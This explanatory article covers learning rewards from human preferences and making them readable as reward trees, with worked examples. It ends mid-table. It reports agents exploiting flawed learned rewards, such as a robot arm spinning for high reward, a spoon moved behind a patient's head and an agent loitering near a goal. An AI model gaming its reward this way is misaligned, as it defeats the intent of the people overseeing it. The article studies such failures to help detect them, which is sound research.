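# Checking what a learned reward rewards when it is written as a few weighted regions

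## What is a reward learned from preferences, and why check it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, set by a rule called the reward function. Programmers can write this rule themselves or have a second program infer it from people's choices. For each choice, a person watches two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the one they prefer. After hundreds or thousands of choices, the second program produces a reward function that fits them.

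That function is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell what a neural network rewards by looking at it. Some researchers therefore restrict the reward to a short list of regions, each a set of situations with a single number attached. A person can read this list before any agent trains on the reward. How well reading the list works as a check is an open question.

### The basic terms

Suppose an agent has to drive a car to a goal. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, such as the car's speed, its distance to the goal and the gap to the car ahead. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. One recorded drive, from start to finish, is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards along it is its *return*.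 Training gradually changes the policy to raise the average return.

Suppose a programmer writes a reward function for driving that subtracts 1 for every second, adds 100 for reaching the goal, and subtracts 20 for a collision, which also ends the drive. A car that reaches the goal after 60 seconds has a return of 40. A car that stays parked for those 60 seconds gets minus 60. A car that crashes after 30 seconds gets minus 50, a better return than the parked car's, which the programmer never intended.

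### Why people compare instead of writing the rule

Professionals make this mistake too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and computed two returns under each: one for a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway, one for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would rank driving below not driving at all. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old manages. The strictest would still have approved a car that crashed 2000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road standards are unfair to it.)

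More tuning would probably not have helped. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had chosen some weights, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and test track used to tune it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the work is also expensive, because an expert has to turn a vague aim into an exact formula.

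For some tasks, nobody has a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, but few could define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. In the paper's method, the agent acts and trains on the current estimate of the reward. At the same time, a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses between them. The program also keeps refitting the reward estimate to all the choices so far. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, and between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach an agent to do a backflip or to drive with the flow of traffic.

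People find it easier to compare clips than to give each one a mark out of ten, and their comparisons are more consistent, partly because marking requires them to keep a scale in mind and the scale drifts. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments that support this.

### From choices to numbers

A judgement that one trajectory is better than another is a *preference label*. To get from labels to rewards, a researcher needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the difference between their returns, $G(A)$ and $G(B)$:

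$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

For two drives with returns of 3 and 1:

$$G(A) - G(B) = 3 - 1 = 2$$
$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

So people should pick drive A about 88 times in 100. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a game in much the same way.

Fitting uses the formula to work back from people's choices to a reward function. The program starts with an arbitrary reward function and computes both returns for every labelled pair. Each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. The program then adjusts the reward function to reduce the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people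 make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) instead uses Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Thurstone's model can also represent how uncertain each trajectory's quality is, though in practice the two models often behave alike.

One consequence of the formula matters for anybody who wants to read the result. Only differences count: as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability at all. If all the clips have the same length, a programmer can add 5 to the reward of every single step and the fit to the labels stays exactly as good. The labels do not say where zero is. (With clips of unequal length the longer one gains more from the added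 constant, and the fit does change.)

This method is still in use, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars. Annotators see two drives and mark the one with the more ethically appropriate actions, and the same formula turns their marks into a reward.

### Three questions about a learned reward

People easily confuse three questions about a learned reward: whether it matches the labels, whether it matches what people want, and whether the trained agent pursues it. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others.

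The match with the labels is the easiest to measure. A researcher keeps some labels out of the fitting and counts how often the reward function picks the same winner as the person did. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward function can score well on this test and still train an agent that fails. The labels came from an oracle, a program that stands in for the person and judges by a known reward function, the true reward. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, a reward learned from more than 52,000 labels agreed with the oracle on 96.6% of the pairs it had not seen. An agent trained on that learned reward folded its arm and spun very fast. It reached the target 10% of the time, against 83% for an agent trained on the true reward.

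The learned reward gave the spinning a return of about 45 and the successful behaviour about 3, so the training algorithm did not cause the problem.

A second task shows where such errors come from. A robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in nearly all the recordings it approached from the front. In those recordings, the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth (positive in front, say, and negative behind) tracked success about as well as the plain distance did. The learned reward depended on the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. This is *causal confusion*, in which the reward depends on something that accompanied good behaviour in the data but did not make it good.

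The accuracy figure does not reveal this because the held-back pairs come from the same recordings as the rest. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that no recording contained and no person judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the same gap for language models and adds that high overall accuracy can hide systematic failure for a minority of the people who gave the labels. The phrase "what people want" is therefore already a simplification, because those people may want different things.

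An agent can behave as if it had a different goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) documents this in agents that received correct feedback throughout training.

### Explaining a network afterwards

If accuracy on labels cannot settle whether a reward is the right one, someone has to inspect the reward itself. Michaud, Gleave and Russell made an early case for this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They gave the example of a car that learns from human drivers. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a learned reward might favour braking when the light is on, even though the light is not why people brake. Watching the finished agent is a poor way to catch this, they argued, since bad driving may come from a bad reward or from bad training. They also thought the reward might be easier to understand than the policy,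 because human goals, though too complicated to write down by hand, would grow more complicated slowly or not at all, while agents could quickly become far more complicated as they became more capable.

Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the reward in small games, then used three methods to find out what the networks had learned. A *saliency map* shows how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel of the input. An *occlusion map* shows how strongly it reacts when patches of the picture are blurred one at a time. *Counterfactual inputs* are pictures that would never occur in the game, which the researchers drew and fed to the network to test a guess. The learning task was easy because they fitted the networks directly to the games' true rewards instead of human preferences. Any oddities they found are likely to be worse with real labels.

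In the simplest game, an agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid and gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. The network received a picture from before each move and one from after it. To compute the reward as the game does, it would have to find the goal in the earlier picture and check whether the agent is there in the later one. The saliency map showed that the network hardly used the earlier picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a cruder rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if not. The two rules agree in this game because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. The hand-drawn pictures supported the guess. The network gave a value close to 1 when the goal was deleted, and near 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on top of one of them.

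The audit found a fault in the learned reward, but when Michaud and colleagues trained agents on that reward in a world with two goals, the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The reward values had all shifted, but reaching a goal still scored slightly more than standing elsewhere, which was enough to lead the agents to a goal. To find a case where the fault would matter, they had to imagine a different world, where the agent would go straight to an object that erases every goal block.

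The results for the Atari games were even less clear. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the maps showed that the network's output depended mostly on the ball, as it should. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display in the corner of the screen. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward's output very noisy, but an agent trained on it without the display still achieved a return of 540, or 58% of what the true reward produced under the same conditions. With the display on, the figure was 41%. In Breakout, it was 39%. These are single comparisons, so the percentages should not carry much weight, but the maps clearly did not indicate which reward would train the better agent.

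Michaud and colleagues attributed the maps' many false alarms to their methods treating every change in the output as equally important, when some changes affect an agent's behavior far more than others. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand leaves the best policy the same, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it considerably, even if the numerical difference is tiny. The maps could also miss real faults, and the paper warned that they might give engineers a false sense of security.

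Work of this kind continues, now mostly on language models. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that adapts tools for inspecting text-generating networks to inspect the networks that supply their rewards.

### Rewards that people can read from the start

The alternative is to restrict the form of the reward function before fitting it. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls an explanation *intrinsic* when the model is readable by design, and *post hoc* when it is produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Saulières applies these terms mainly to policies, but they fit rewards equally well, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) finds the same division in current research on language models. A post hoc explanation is separate from the reward and can describe it incorrectly. If the reward is readable by design, people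 can inspect the same function that the agent trains on.

Making a reward readable limits what it can express, and how much depends on its form. The most readable reward is linear. It multiplies each of a few *features*, which are measured quantities such as speed or distance to the goal, by a weight and adds the results. Earlier preference learning often worked this way. But a linear reward on speed can only favor higher speeds or lower speeds, and a car in town should not simply go as fast or as slowly as possible. An engineer can fix this by adding a feature for the difference from 50 km/h, but is then back to writing the reward by hand. Neural networks are at the other extreme of readability. Christiano and colleagues used them because their simulated robots had dozens of joints and directions of movement, and their Atari games came with no ready-made features.

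Weighted regions sit in between. Bewley and Lecue obtain them by writing the reward as a decision tree, a *reward tree*, whose yes-or-no tests sort every situation into exactly one region. For the car, an invented example might read:

- less than 2 metres from another vehicle: minus 4 per step
- otherwise, less than 5 metres from the goal: plus 3 per step
- anywhere else: minus 1 per step

This reward can express relationships that no linear reward on the same two distances can, such as the gap to the next vehicle mattering a great deal below 2 metres and not at all above. It is also crude, since it penalises a gap of 1.9 metres exactly as much as a gap of 10 centimetres. But a reader can see without a saliency map that it does not include pedestrians.

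## How is a learned reward turned into a few weighted regions?

A reward tree begins as a single region that contains every situation. The learning algorithm cuts this region in two, then cuts one of the pieces, and so on. Each cut is a yes-or-no test that compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether the goal is at least 5 metres away. The final regions, called the *leaves* of the tree, are therefore rectangles if the tree uses two features and higher-dimensional boxes if it uses more. A tree with 20 leaves contains 19 tests.

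Each region has a *weight*, which is the reward for every step the agent spends there. The number of steps a trajectory spends in a region is its *dwell time* in that region. The return of trajectory $i$ is then

$$G_i = \sum_l n_{il}\, r_l$$

where $n_{il}$ is the trajectory's dwell time in region $l$ and $r_l$ is the region's weight. Under the invented car reward above, a drive that spends 2 steps close to another vehicle, 10 near the goal and 30 anywhere else has a return of

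$$2 \times (-4) + 10 \times 3 + 30 \times (-1) = -8$$

The order of the steps doesn't affect the return. A car that spends ten steps near the goal and then drives off gets the same return as one that finishes there, if both cars spend the same amount of time in each region.

Adding up steps in this way assumes that the people who gave the labels judged trajectories the same way. Bewley and Lecue, who introduced reward trees, adopted this assumption mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they list reasons to doubt it. People remember the end of an experience and its most intense moments better than the rest. They may also judge a drive by what nearly happened, or by what they expect to happen next. To reduce the effect of memory, the experimenters showed the two trajectories side by side in looping videos, with no time limit.

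A tree is also limited to testing the features people supply. For three flying tasks with simulated jets, Bewley and colleagues consulted aerospace engineers and condensed 78 raw numbers per step into 30 features, such as altitude and the distance to another aircraft.

### A return for each trajectory

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers in whichever direction improves the fit. This fails for thresholds. If no recorded step lies between 5 metres and 5.01 metres, moving a threshold from one to the other leaves the fit unchanged, so there is no direction to follow. Trying every possible tree would take far too long. Bewley and Lecue therefore break the task into four smaller ones: estimate a return for each trajectory, turn the returns into weights, grow the tree, and prune it.

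The first stage ignores what happens inside the trajectories and ranks them like players in a chess league. Each label is a number $y_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the probability that trajectory $i$ is better than trajectory $j$. Thurstone's model, with its normal curve, converts the label into a difference in return. A label of 0.5 implies no difference, and a label of 0.9 implies a difference of about 1.28. The algorithm then looks for the returns $g_i$ whose differences come closest to all of these numbers:

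$$\min_{g} \sum_{(i,j)} \left[\Phi^{-1}(y_{ij}) - (g_i - g_j)\right]^2$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A label of exactly 0 or 1 would imply an infinite difference, so the method clips labels to keep them slightly away from those values. Every trajectory must also be connected to every other by a chain of comparisons, because two groups with no comparisons between them have no common scale.

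Bewley and Lecue first tried the more popular Bradley–Terry model at this stage. It gave most trajectories a return close to zero and a few a return thousands of times larger, and one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking. The two algorithms they used may explain the skew, because both estimate the exponential of the return instead of the return itself.

### Sharing the return out over time

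The second stage has to decide which steps earned the return. A person who preferred one drive may have liked its smooth start or its neat parking, and the label does not record which. The algorithm assumes nothing and gives every step an equal share of its trajectory's return. A region's weight is the average share of all the recorded steps inside it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

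where $T_i$ is the number of steps in trajectory $i$.

For example, suppose three trajectories of 10 steps each have estimated returns of 10, 5 and 0. The tree has two regions, one near the goal and one far from it.

| Trajectory | Estimated return | Share per step | Steps near | Steps far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The weights are:

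$$r_{\text{near}} = \frac{6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0}{8} = 0.875$$

$$r_{\text{far}} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0}{22} \approx 0.364$$

Multiplying these weights by the dwell times gives predicted returns of 6.70 for A, 4.66 for B and 3.64 for C. These are still in the right order, so the reward agrees with every label. But the gap between best and worst has shrunk from 10 to about 3, because averaging keeps the total at 15 while moving some of the reward from good trajectories to bad ones.

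Trajectory C spent all its time far from the goal and has a return of 0, which suggests that being far away is worth nothing. The formula still gives "far" a weight of 0.364 per step, all of it from the 12 steps that A and B spent there on their way to better regions. The formula can also give "near" too low a weight. If A owed its whole return to its 6 steps near the goal, each of those steps would be worth 1.67, but the weight of "near" could not exceed 1 because no step has a share larger than 1.

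### Growing and pruning the tree

So far the regions were given. To find them, the third stage starts with all the recorded steps in one region and looks for the cut that best separates large shares from small ones. It measures the spread inside a region by taking each step's share, subtracting the region's weight, squaring the result and adding up over the steps:

$$S_l = \sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i} - r_l\right)^2$$

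In the example, a single region containing all 30 steps has a weight of 0.5 and a spread of 5. Cutting it into near and far regions leaves a spread of about 0.38 in one and 3.09 in the other, for a total of 3.47. The algorithm computes this total for every region, feature and threshold that occurs in the data, makes the cut that lowers it most, and repeats until the tree reaches a maximum size. Statisticians call the result a regression tree, and fast software for growing one already existed. Cutting a region doesn't change the weights outside it, so each possible cut takes little compute to test.

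The search is *greedy*, meaning that it makes the best cut available at each step and never undoes it. It may therefore miss two cuts that are useful only together.

A large tree fits the data closely but is hard to read and may fit accidents. The fourth stage therefore removes tests one at a time, merging two regions at each step, until only one region is left. For every tree along the way, the algorithm computes

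$$\text{misfit to the labels} + \alpha \times \text{number of regions}$$

and keeps the tree with the lowest total. The constant $\alpha$ is the price of an extra region. In a maze task where the agent had to reach food and avoid lava, Bewley and Lecue found that the total was lowest at nine regions. This is also the first time since the returns were estimated that their method goes back to the labels themselves.

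The four stages can run once on a fixed set of recordings or many times while the agent trains. When they run many times, the agent's new trajectories join the collection, people compare some of them, and the reward changes. To choose the pairs, Bewley and Lecue estimate each weight's uncertainty from the spread inside its region, then favour trajectories whose returns are or might be high. Good behaviour therefore gets more labels, so the reward becomes better at separating good from very good than bad from very bad. They also ask for more labels in later batches, since early trajectories would otherwise collect too many comparisons. For 100 trajectories and 600 labels in ten batches, their formula gives about 5 labels in the first batch and 115 in the last.

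### Why not fit the weights more closely?

Even sharing seems to leave some of the information in the dwell times unused. Least squares, a standard alternative, picks the weights whose predicted returns are closest to the estimated ones. In the three-trajectory example, it would give "near" a weight of 1.68 and "far" a weight of 0.07. The predicted returns would be 10.36, 3.93 and 0.71, which are much closer to 10, 5 and 0 than those from even sharing. It would also remove nearly all of the unearned reward for being far away.

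Bewley and Lecue started with least squares and gave it up, partly because its weights were brittle. Regions that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step, ended up with extreme weights, and many other regions ended up near zero. A small change to the example is enough to show the problem. Suppose that one of A's four far steps was on a bridge that neither B nor C crossed, and that the tree has a separate region for the bridge. The weights become:

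| Region | Least squares | Even sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Near the goal | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| Far from the goal | 0 | 0.333 |
| On the bridge | −5 | 1 |

The least-squares weights reproduce all three returns exactly, but they put the heaviest penalty in the tree on a bridge that only the best trajectory crossed. Dividing each return evenly among its steps errs the other way, giving the bridge the highest weight based on one step. This error is limited because each weight is an average, so it must lie between the smallest and largest per-step shares.

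The other objection to least squares was that it is slow. The weights depend on one another, so every candidate cut requires solving for all the weights in the tree again. In the aircraft tasks, 200 flights of 20 steps with 30 features would produce up to about 120,000 candidates for the first cut.

Bewley and Lecue also rejected a more elegant method because it was too slow. They used TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that rates individual video game players from the results of team matches, and treated regions as players, trajectories as teams and labels as match results. For a fixed set of regions, they found the weights very plausible. But a cut replaces one player with two, and TrueSkill then has to start again, which took on the order of seconds per candidate. At one second each, those 120,000 candidates would take more than 33 hours.

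The rule that rewards "far" in the example was chosen because it was robust and fast, without any argument that people's preferences are spread evenly over time. It has since contributed to causal confusion in learned rewards. The rule does help anyone checking a tree, because every weight can be traced to a list of trajectories, their returns and the number of steps each spent in the region.

### The revision of 2022

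Later in 2022, Bewley and colleagues kept even sharing but changed how the tree grows. The original criterion has only a loose connection to the labels. A cut can reduce the spread of the shares considerably without changing which trajectory wins in any pair. The revised algorithm instead counts the labels that the tree gets wrong:

$$\ell = \text{number of labelled pairs in which the preferred trajectory does not have the higher return}$$

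It then makes the cut that reduces this count most. In the three-trajectory example, a single region gives every trajectory a predicted return of 5. Ties count as errors, so the tree gets all three labels wrong. After the cut into near and far, it gets all three right, so it stops growing. The original algorithm would go on to cut "far" to separate C's steps from those of A and B, then rely on pruning to remove the unneeded cuts.

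The researchers compared the two criteria by training agents on rewards learned from an oracle's labels in the three flying tasks. They measured how far each agent fell short of one given the oracle's own reward, as a share of the gap between that agent and one that acted at random. Lower is better, and the figures are medians of ten runs.

| Task | Original criterion | Revised criterion |
|---|---|---|
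| Follow another jet in formation | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Chase a jet that turns at random | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Approach a runway | 6.2% | 5.0% |

The improvement is large in two tasks and small in the third. A criterion based on the probability of each label, instead of a count of errors, was far slower and more prone to overfitting.

A second change is that the revised algorithm discards the tree after every flight and grows a new one from a single region, using all the labels so far. The original algorithm kept growing the tree it already had, so a poor early cut, made when there were few labels, could affect all later growth. In the main experiments, each new flight was compared with about five randomly chosen earlier flights, giving 1,000 labels over 200 flights. The regions could change completely from one update to the next, but in practice they tended to settle, since five more labels make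 little difference once there are hundreds.

The revision also sets the reward's zero point, which the labels do not determine, by making the weights either all positive or all negative. In the landing task, a flight can end early, and an early end usually means success. The researchers use negative weights there because positive ones would reward the agent for staying in the air. In the other two tasks, every flight has the same length, so the choice is arbitrary. The researchers found positive weights slightly easier to read in those tasks, but they say they had no experiment to support this.

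For the first stage, the revised method returns to the Bradley–Terry model, now fitted by gradient descent. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this avoids clipping the labels, which had biased the probabilities. The change made little difference to the results. In the later stages, the tree stops growing at 100 regions, and pruning applies a penalty of 0.005 per region. If the misfit is the share of labels that the tree gets wrong, as in the paper's graphs, pruning keeps a region only if it corrects at least 5 of every 1,000 labels. The finished trees had around 20 regions.

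### Trees trained like neural networks

Thresholds on single features are useful when the features mean something, as altitude does, but a reader learns almost nothing from a test of whether one pixel in a camera image is brighter than some value. Kalra and Brown (2023) wanted a tree that could learn directly from pixels, so in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* they replaced the yes-or-no tests with probabilities that change smoothly as the numbers in the tree change. They could then train the tree by gradient descent, in one stage instead of four.

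Each test multiplies the inputs by a list of coefficients, adds an offset and converts the result into the probability of taking the left branch:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of coefficients, $b$ is the offset, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the test is. A situation goes down both branches at once, in different proportions, which is called *soft routing*. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

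The reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by these probabilities:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_l P_l(\mathbf{x})\, q_l$$

where $P_l(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability of reaching leaf $l$ and $q_l$ is the reward at that leaf.

As an illustration, take a tree with one test on the distance to the goal, centred on 5 metres, with a coefficient of minus 1 per metre and $\beta = 1$. The "near" leaf has a reward of 0.9 and the "far" leaf 0.1. At 4 metres, the probability of "near" is about 0.73 and the reward is

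$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68$$

At 6 metres the reward is about 0.32. It rises gradually as the agent approaches, whereas an ordinary reward tree would jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at the threshold. With $\beta = 10$, the slope is so steep that the reward at 4 metres is within 0.001 of 0.9.

Kalra and Brown tested two kinds of leaf. A *class leaf* takes its reward from a list that the programmer sets in advance, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and learns a probability for each. An *interpolation leaf* needs only a lowest and a highest reward, and learns a value between them. For example, if the range is 0 to 3, a leaf three quarters of the way up has a reward of 2.25.

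The difference matters most when someone wants a single number from the leaf. During training, a class leaf contributes the average of its listed rewards, weighted by their probabilities, but when read on its own it outputs the most probable reward. For example, a leaf with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for rewards 0 to 3 contributes 2 during training but outputs 3 when read on its own. An interpolation leaf gives the same value in both cases.

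The researchers compared the two kinds of leaves on small grids whose squares showed handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with the digit as the true reward. On their own, the class leaves produced rewards of only 0 or 3, and agents trained on them earned 71.7% of the best possible return. With interpolation leaves, agents earned 98.1% using the averaged reward and 95.3% using the reward of a single leaf.

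Kalra and Brown fit all the coefficients, offsets and leaves together under the Bradley–Terry model, just as they would fit a neural network. They don't estimate returns or share them out evenly at any stage. In the three-trajectory example, suppose that the regions are fixed and the rewards may range from 0 to 1. The returns in the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C then differ by 4, 6 and 2 times the gap between the weights of "near" and "far". Widening the gap makes every label more probable, so training pushes "near" towards 1 and "far" towards 0, which removes the unearned reward. But "far" approaches 0 only because the programmer chose that range, and a range from 5 to 6 would fit these labels equally well.

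### Reading a soft tree

The averaged reward is no longer a list of weighted regions, because every leaf contributes something to every situation. To get regions back, Kalra and Brown find the leaf with the highest probability of being reached,

$$l^* = \arg\max_l P_l(\mathbf{x})$$

and use only that leaf's reward. Each situation then belongs to one leaf again, and the agent can train on this simplified reward instead of the averaged one.

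A reader can find the most probable leaf by multiplying the probabilities along each path and comparing the results. Taking the more probable branch at each test can lead to a less probable leaf. Suppose the first test sends a situation left with a probability of 0.6 and right with a probability of 0.4. The next test on the left divides it evenly between two leaves, so each has a probability of 0.3. The next test on the right sends it to one leaf with a probability of 0.9, so that leaf has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is the most probable leaf, but a reader who took the more probable branch at the first test would miss it.

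Boundaries are also harder to read. A test that adds up many inputs cuts the space along a slanted plane, so the regions are no longer boxes with a threshold on each side. Bewley, Lawry and Richards had avoided gradient-trained trees for this reason. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) makes a similar point about trees that represent policies instead of rewards. A reader of a soft tree has to follow several paths at once, and cannot read the number at a leaf as its contribution to the output because the tree multiplies it by a probability.

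In the Atari games, Kalra and Brown made each test more powerful by adding a convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in an image. The tree's structure is still visible, but nobody can understand such a test by reading its coefficients. The researchers instead sorted recorded game screens by their probability of going left and looked at the screens with the highest and lowest probabilities. This is the kind of post hoc explanation that readable rewards were supposed to make unnecessary, though it now applies to one test at a time.

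One possible remedy is to simplify soft tests during training. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages each test to depend mainly on a few inputs. The tests are still slanted, but a reader has fewer coefficients to consider. The paper applies the penalty to policies and does not test whether it would work as well for a reward tree trained on preference labels.

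### Other readable rewards from 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects make rewards readable without using weighted regions. Some address a limitation of dwell times, which do not record order. A reward tree whose features describe only the current step cannot distinguish a robot that collects a parcel and then visits the depot from one that visits the depot first. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) starts from a formula in temporal logic, a language for requirements about what happens over time, such as always avoiding an obstacle and eventually reaching a goal. The method uses people's comparisons to weight each part of the formula while preserving safety guarantees. The researchers tested it on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data.

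Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, return to linear rewards and focus on choosing their terms. Their process starts from a description of the task, identifies which measurable outcomes matter, and uses a diagram of causes and effects to select a small set of them as reward terms. It then asks for preferences to narrow down the weights. A reward tree ends up with one weight per region, but this method tracks the whole range of weights that agree with the preferences so far, so a reader can see how much is still undecided. It stops when the range is small enough.

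Other researchers have language models write the reward as a computer program. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, finds such programs fairly easy to read and modify. It warns that the hard part becomes dividing up the task and choosing what to measure, and that a program can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts written rules from preference data and uses them to reward language models.

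Reward learning can also use a decision tree to label training data, with a separate model as the reward. Bukharin et al. (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, rank several feedback signals by importance and build a tree from the ranking. The tree compares pairs of trajectories to produce preference labels, and a reward model learns from those labels. The tree shows how the pairs were labeled, but the agent trains on the reward model.

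## What do the weights say about the behaviour the reward favours?

An agent often does not head for the region with the highest weight in a reward tree, although readers are likely to assume it will. A weight is the reward per step in a region, so a high weight adds little to the agent's return if the agent can spend only a few steps there. The return also depends on what ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

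### The loitering agent

Suppose an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal, and its reward has three regions:

- at the goal: 1.0 per step
- near the goal: 0.8 per step
- anywhere else: 0 per step

The order looks right, since being closer is always worth more. But suppose that reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent that goes straight there spends 5 steps elsewhere, 3 near the goal and 1 at the goal:

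$$5 \times 0 + 3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 1.0 = 3.4$$

An agent that stops just short of the goal spends 5 steps elsewhere and the other 15 near it:

$$5 \times 0 + 15 \times 0.8 = 12$$

Training therefore favours an agent that stays beside the goal until time runs out. Stepping onto the goal would replace 12 steps worth 0.8 each with a single step worth 1. The goal's weight would have to exceed 9.6 for the agent to earn more by stepping onto it.

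Subtracting 1 from every weight gives 0 at the goal, −0.2 near it and −1 elsewhere. The order of the weights and the gaps between them stay the same, but going to the goal earns −5.6 and loitering earns −8, so the reward now favours going to the goal.

Whether the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal matters just as much. If it continues, the agent can stay at the goal for the remaining 12 steps, which earns more reward than loitering under either set of weights.

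| Behaviour | Original weights | Each weight minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal, which ends the episode | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Loiter near the goal | 12 | −8 |
| Go to the goal and stay there (no early ending) | 14.4 | −5.6 |

Small changes to the task can also reverse the result. With the original weights, an early ending and a limit of 9 steps, loitering earns 3.2, which is less than going to the goal earns. With a limit of 10 steps, loitering earns 4.0, which is more. If the agent cannot stop or turn round, like a ball rolling downhill, it may have no way to loiter. The list of weights doesn't show any of this, so a reader also has to know the task.

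Subtracting a constant doesn't always work. Suppose a crash also ends the episode, and the agent can crash after 2 steps elsewhere. Crashing earns 0 with the original weights, which is the worst result available, but after the subtraction it earns −2, which is the best. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined had a similar fault. When every weight is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode early, even by crashing, and when every weight is positive, it gains by keeping the episode going.

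Adding a constant $c$ to every weight adds $c \times T$ to the return of an episode with $T$ steps. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the same. Bewley and Lecue assumed fixed-length episodes when they introduced reward trees, so the choice of zero point for the weights could not affect which behaviour was best.

### Why labels may leave the zero point open

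Suppose people compare two clips of 5 steps each. The first has 3 steps near the goal and 2 elsewhere, and the second has 1 near and 4 elsewhere. With the original weights, their returns are 2.4 and 0.8. After the subtraction, they are −2.6 and −4.2. The difference is 1.6 both times, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 83% of the time with either set of weights. Collecting more labels on equally long clips therefore can't show which set is correct.

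Comparing clips of different lengths can help show whether the original or the reduced weights better match people's preferences. If people compare the full 9-step trip to the goal with the full 20 steps of loitering, the original weights imply that they will almost always prefer the loitering, while the reduced weights imply that they will prefer the trip 92% of the time. A few labels on such pairs would be almost enough to decide between the two sets of weights.

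Bewley and colleagues follow a convention of giving all the weights in a tree the same sign, which is negative in the landing task. They argue that this makes the tree easier to read, because readers find it awkward to weigh more of a negative reward against less of a positive one.

They apply the convention by setting either the lowest or the highest estimated return to zero before dividing the returns among the steps. They state that this doesn't affect how well the reward reproduces the preferences. That is true of the estimated returns. It is also true of the finished weights if all trajectories have the same length, but may not be if the lengths differ.

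Suppose the only data are the trip to the goal and the loitering, and that people prefer the trip. Say the first stage of the algorithm puts its return 3.6 higher. Even sharing then gives these results, leaving out a rescaling that does not affect the order:

| | Lowest return set to 0 | Highest return set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the goal | 0.4 | 0 |
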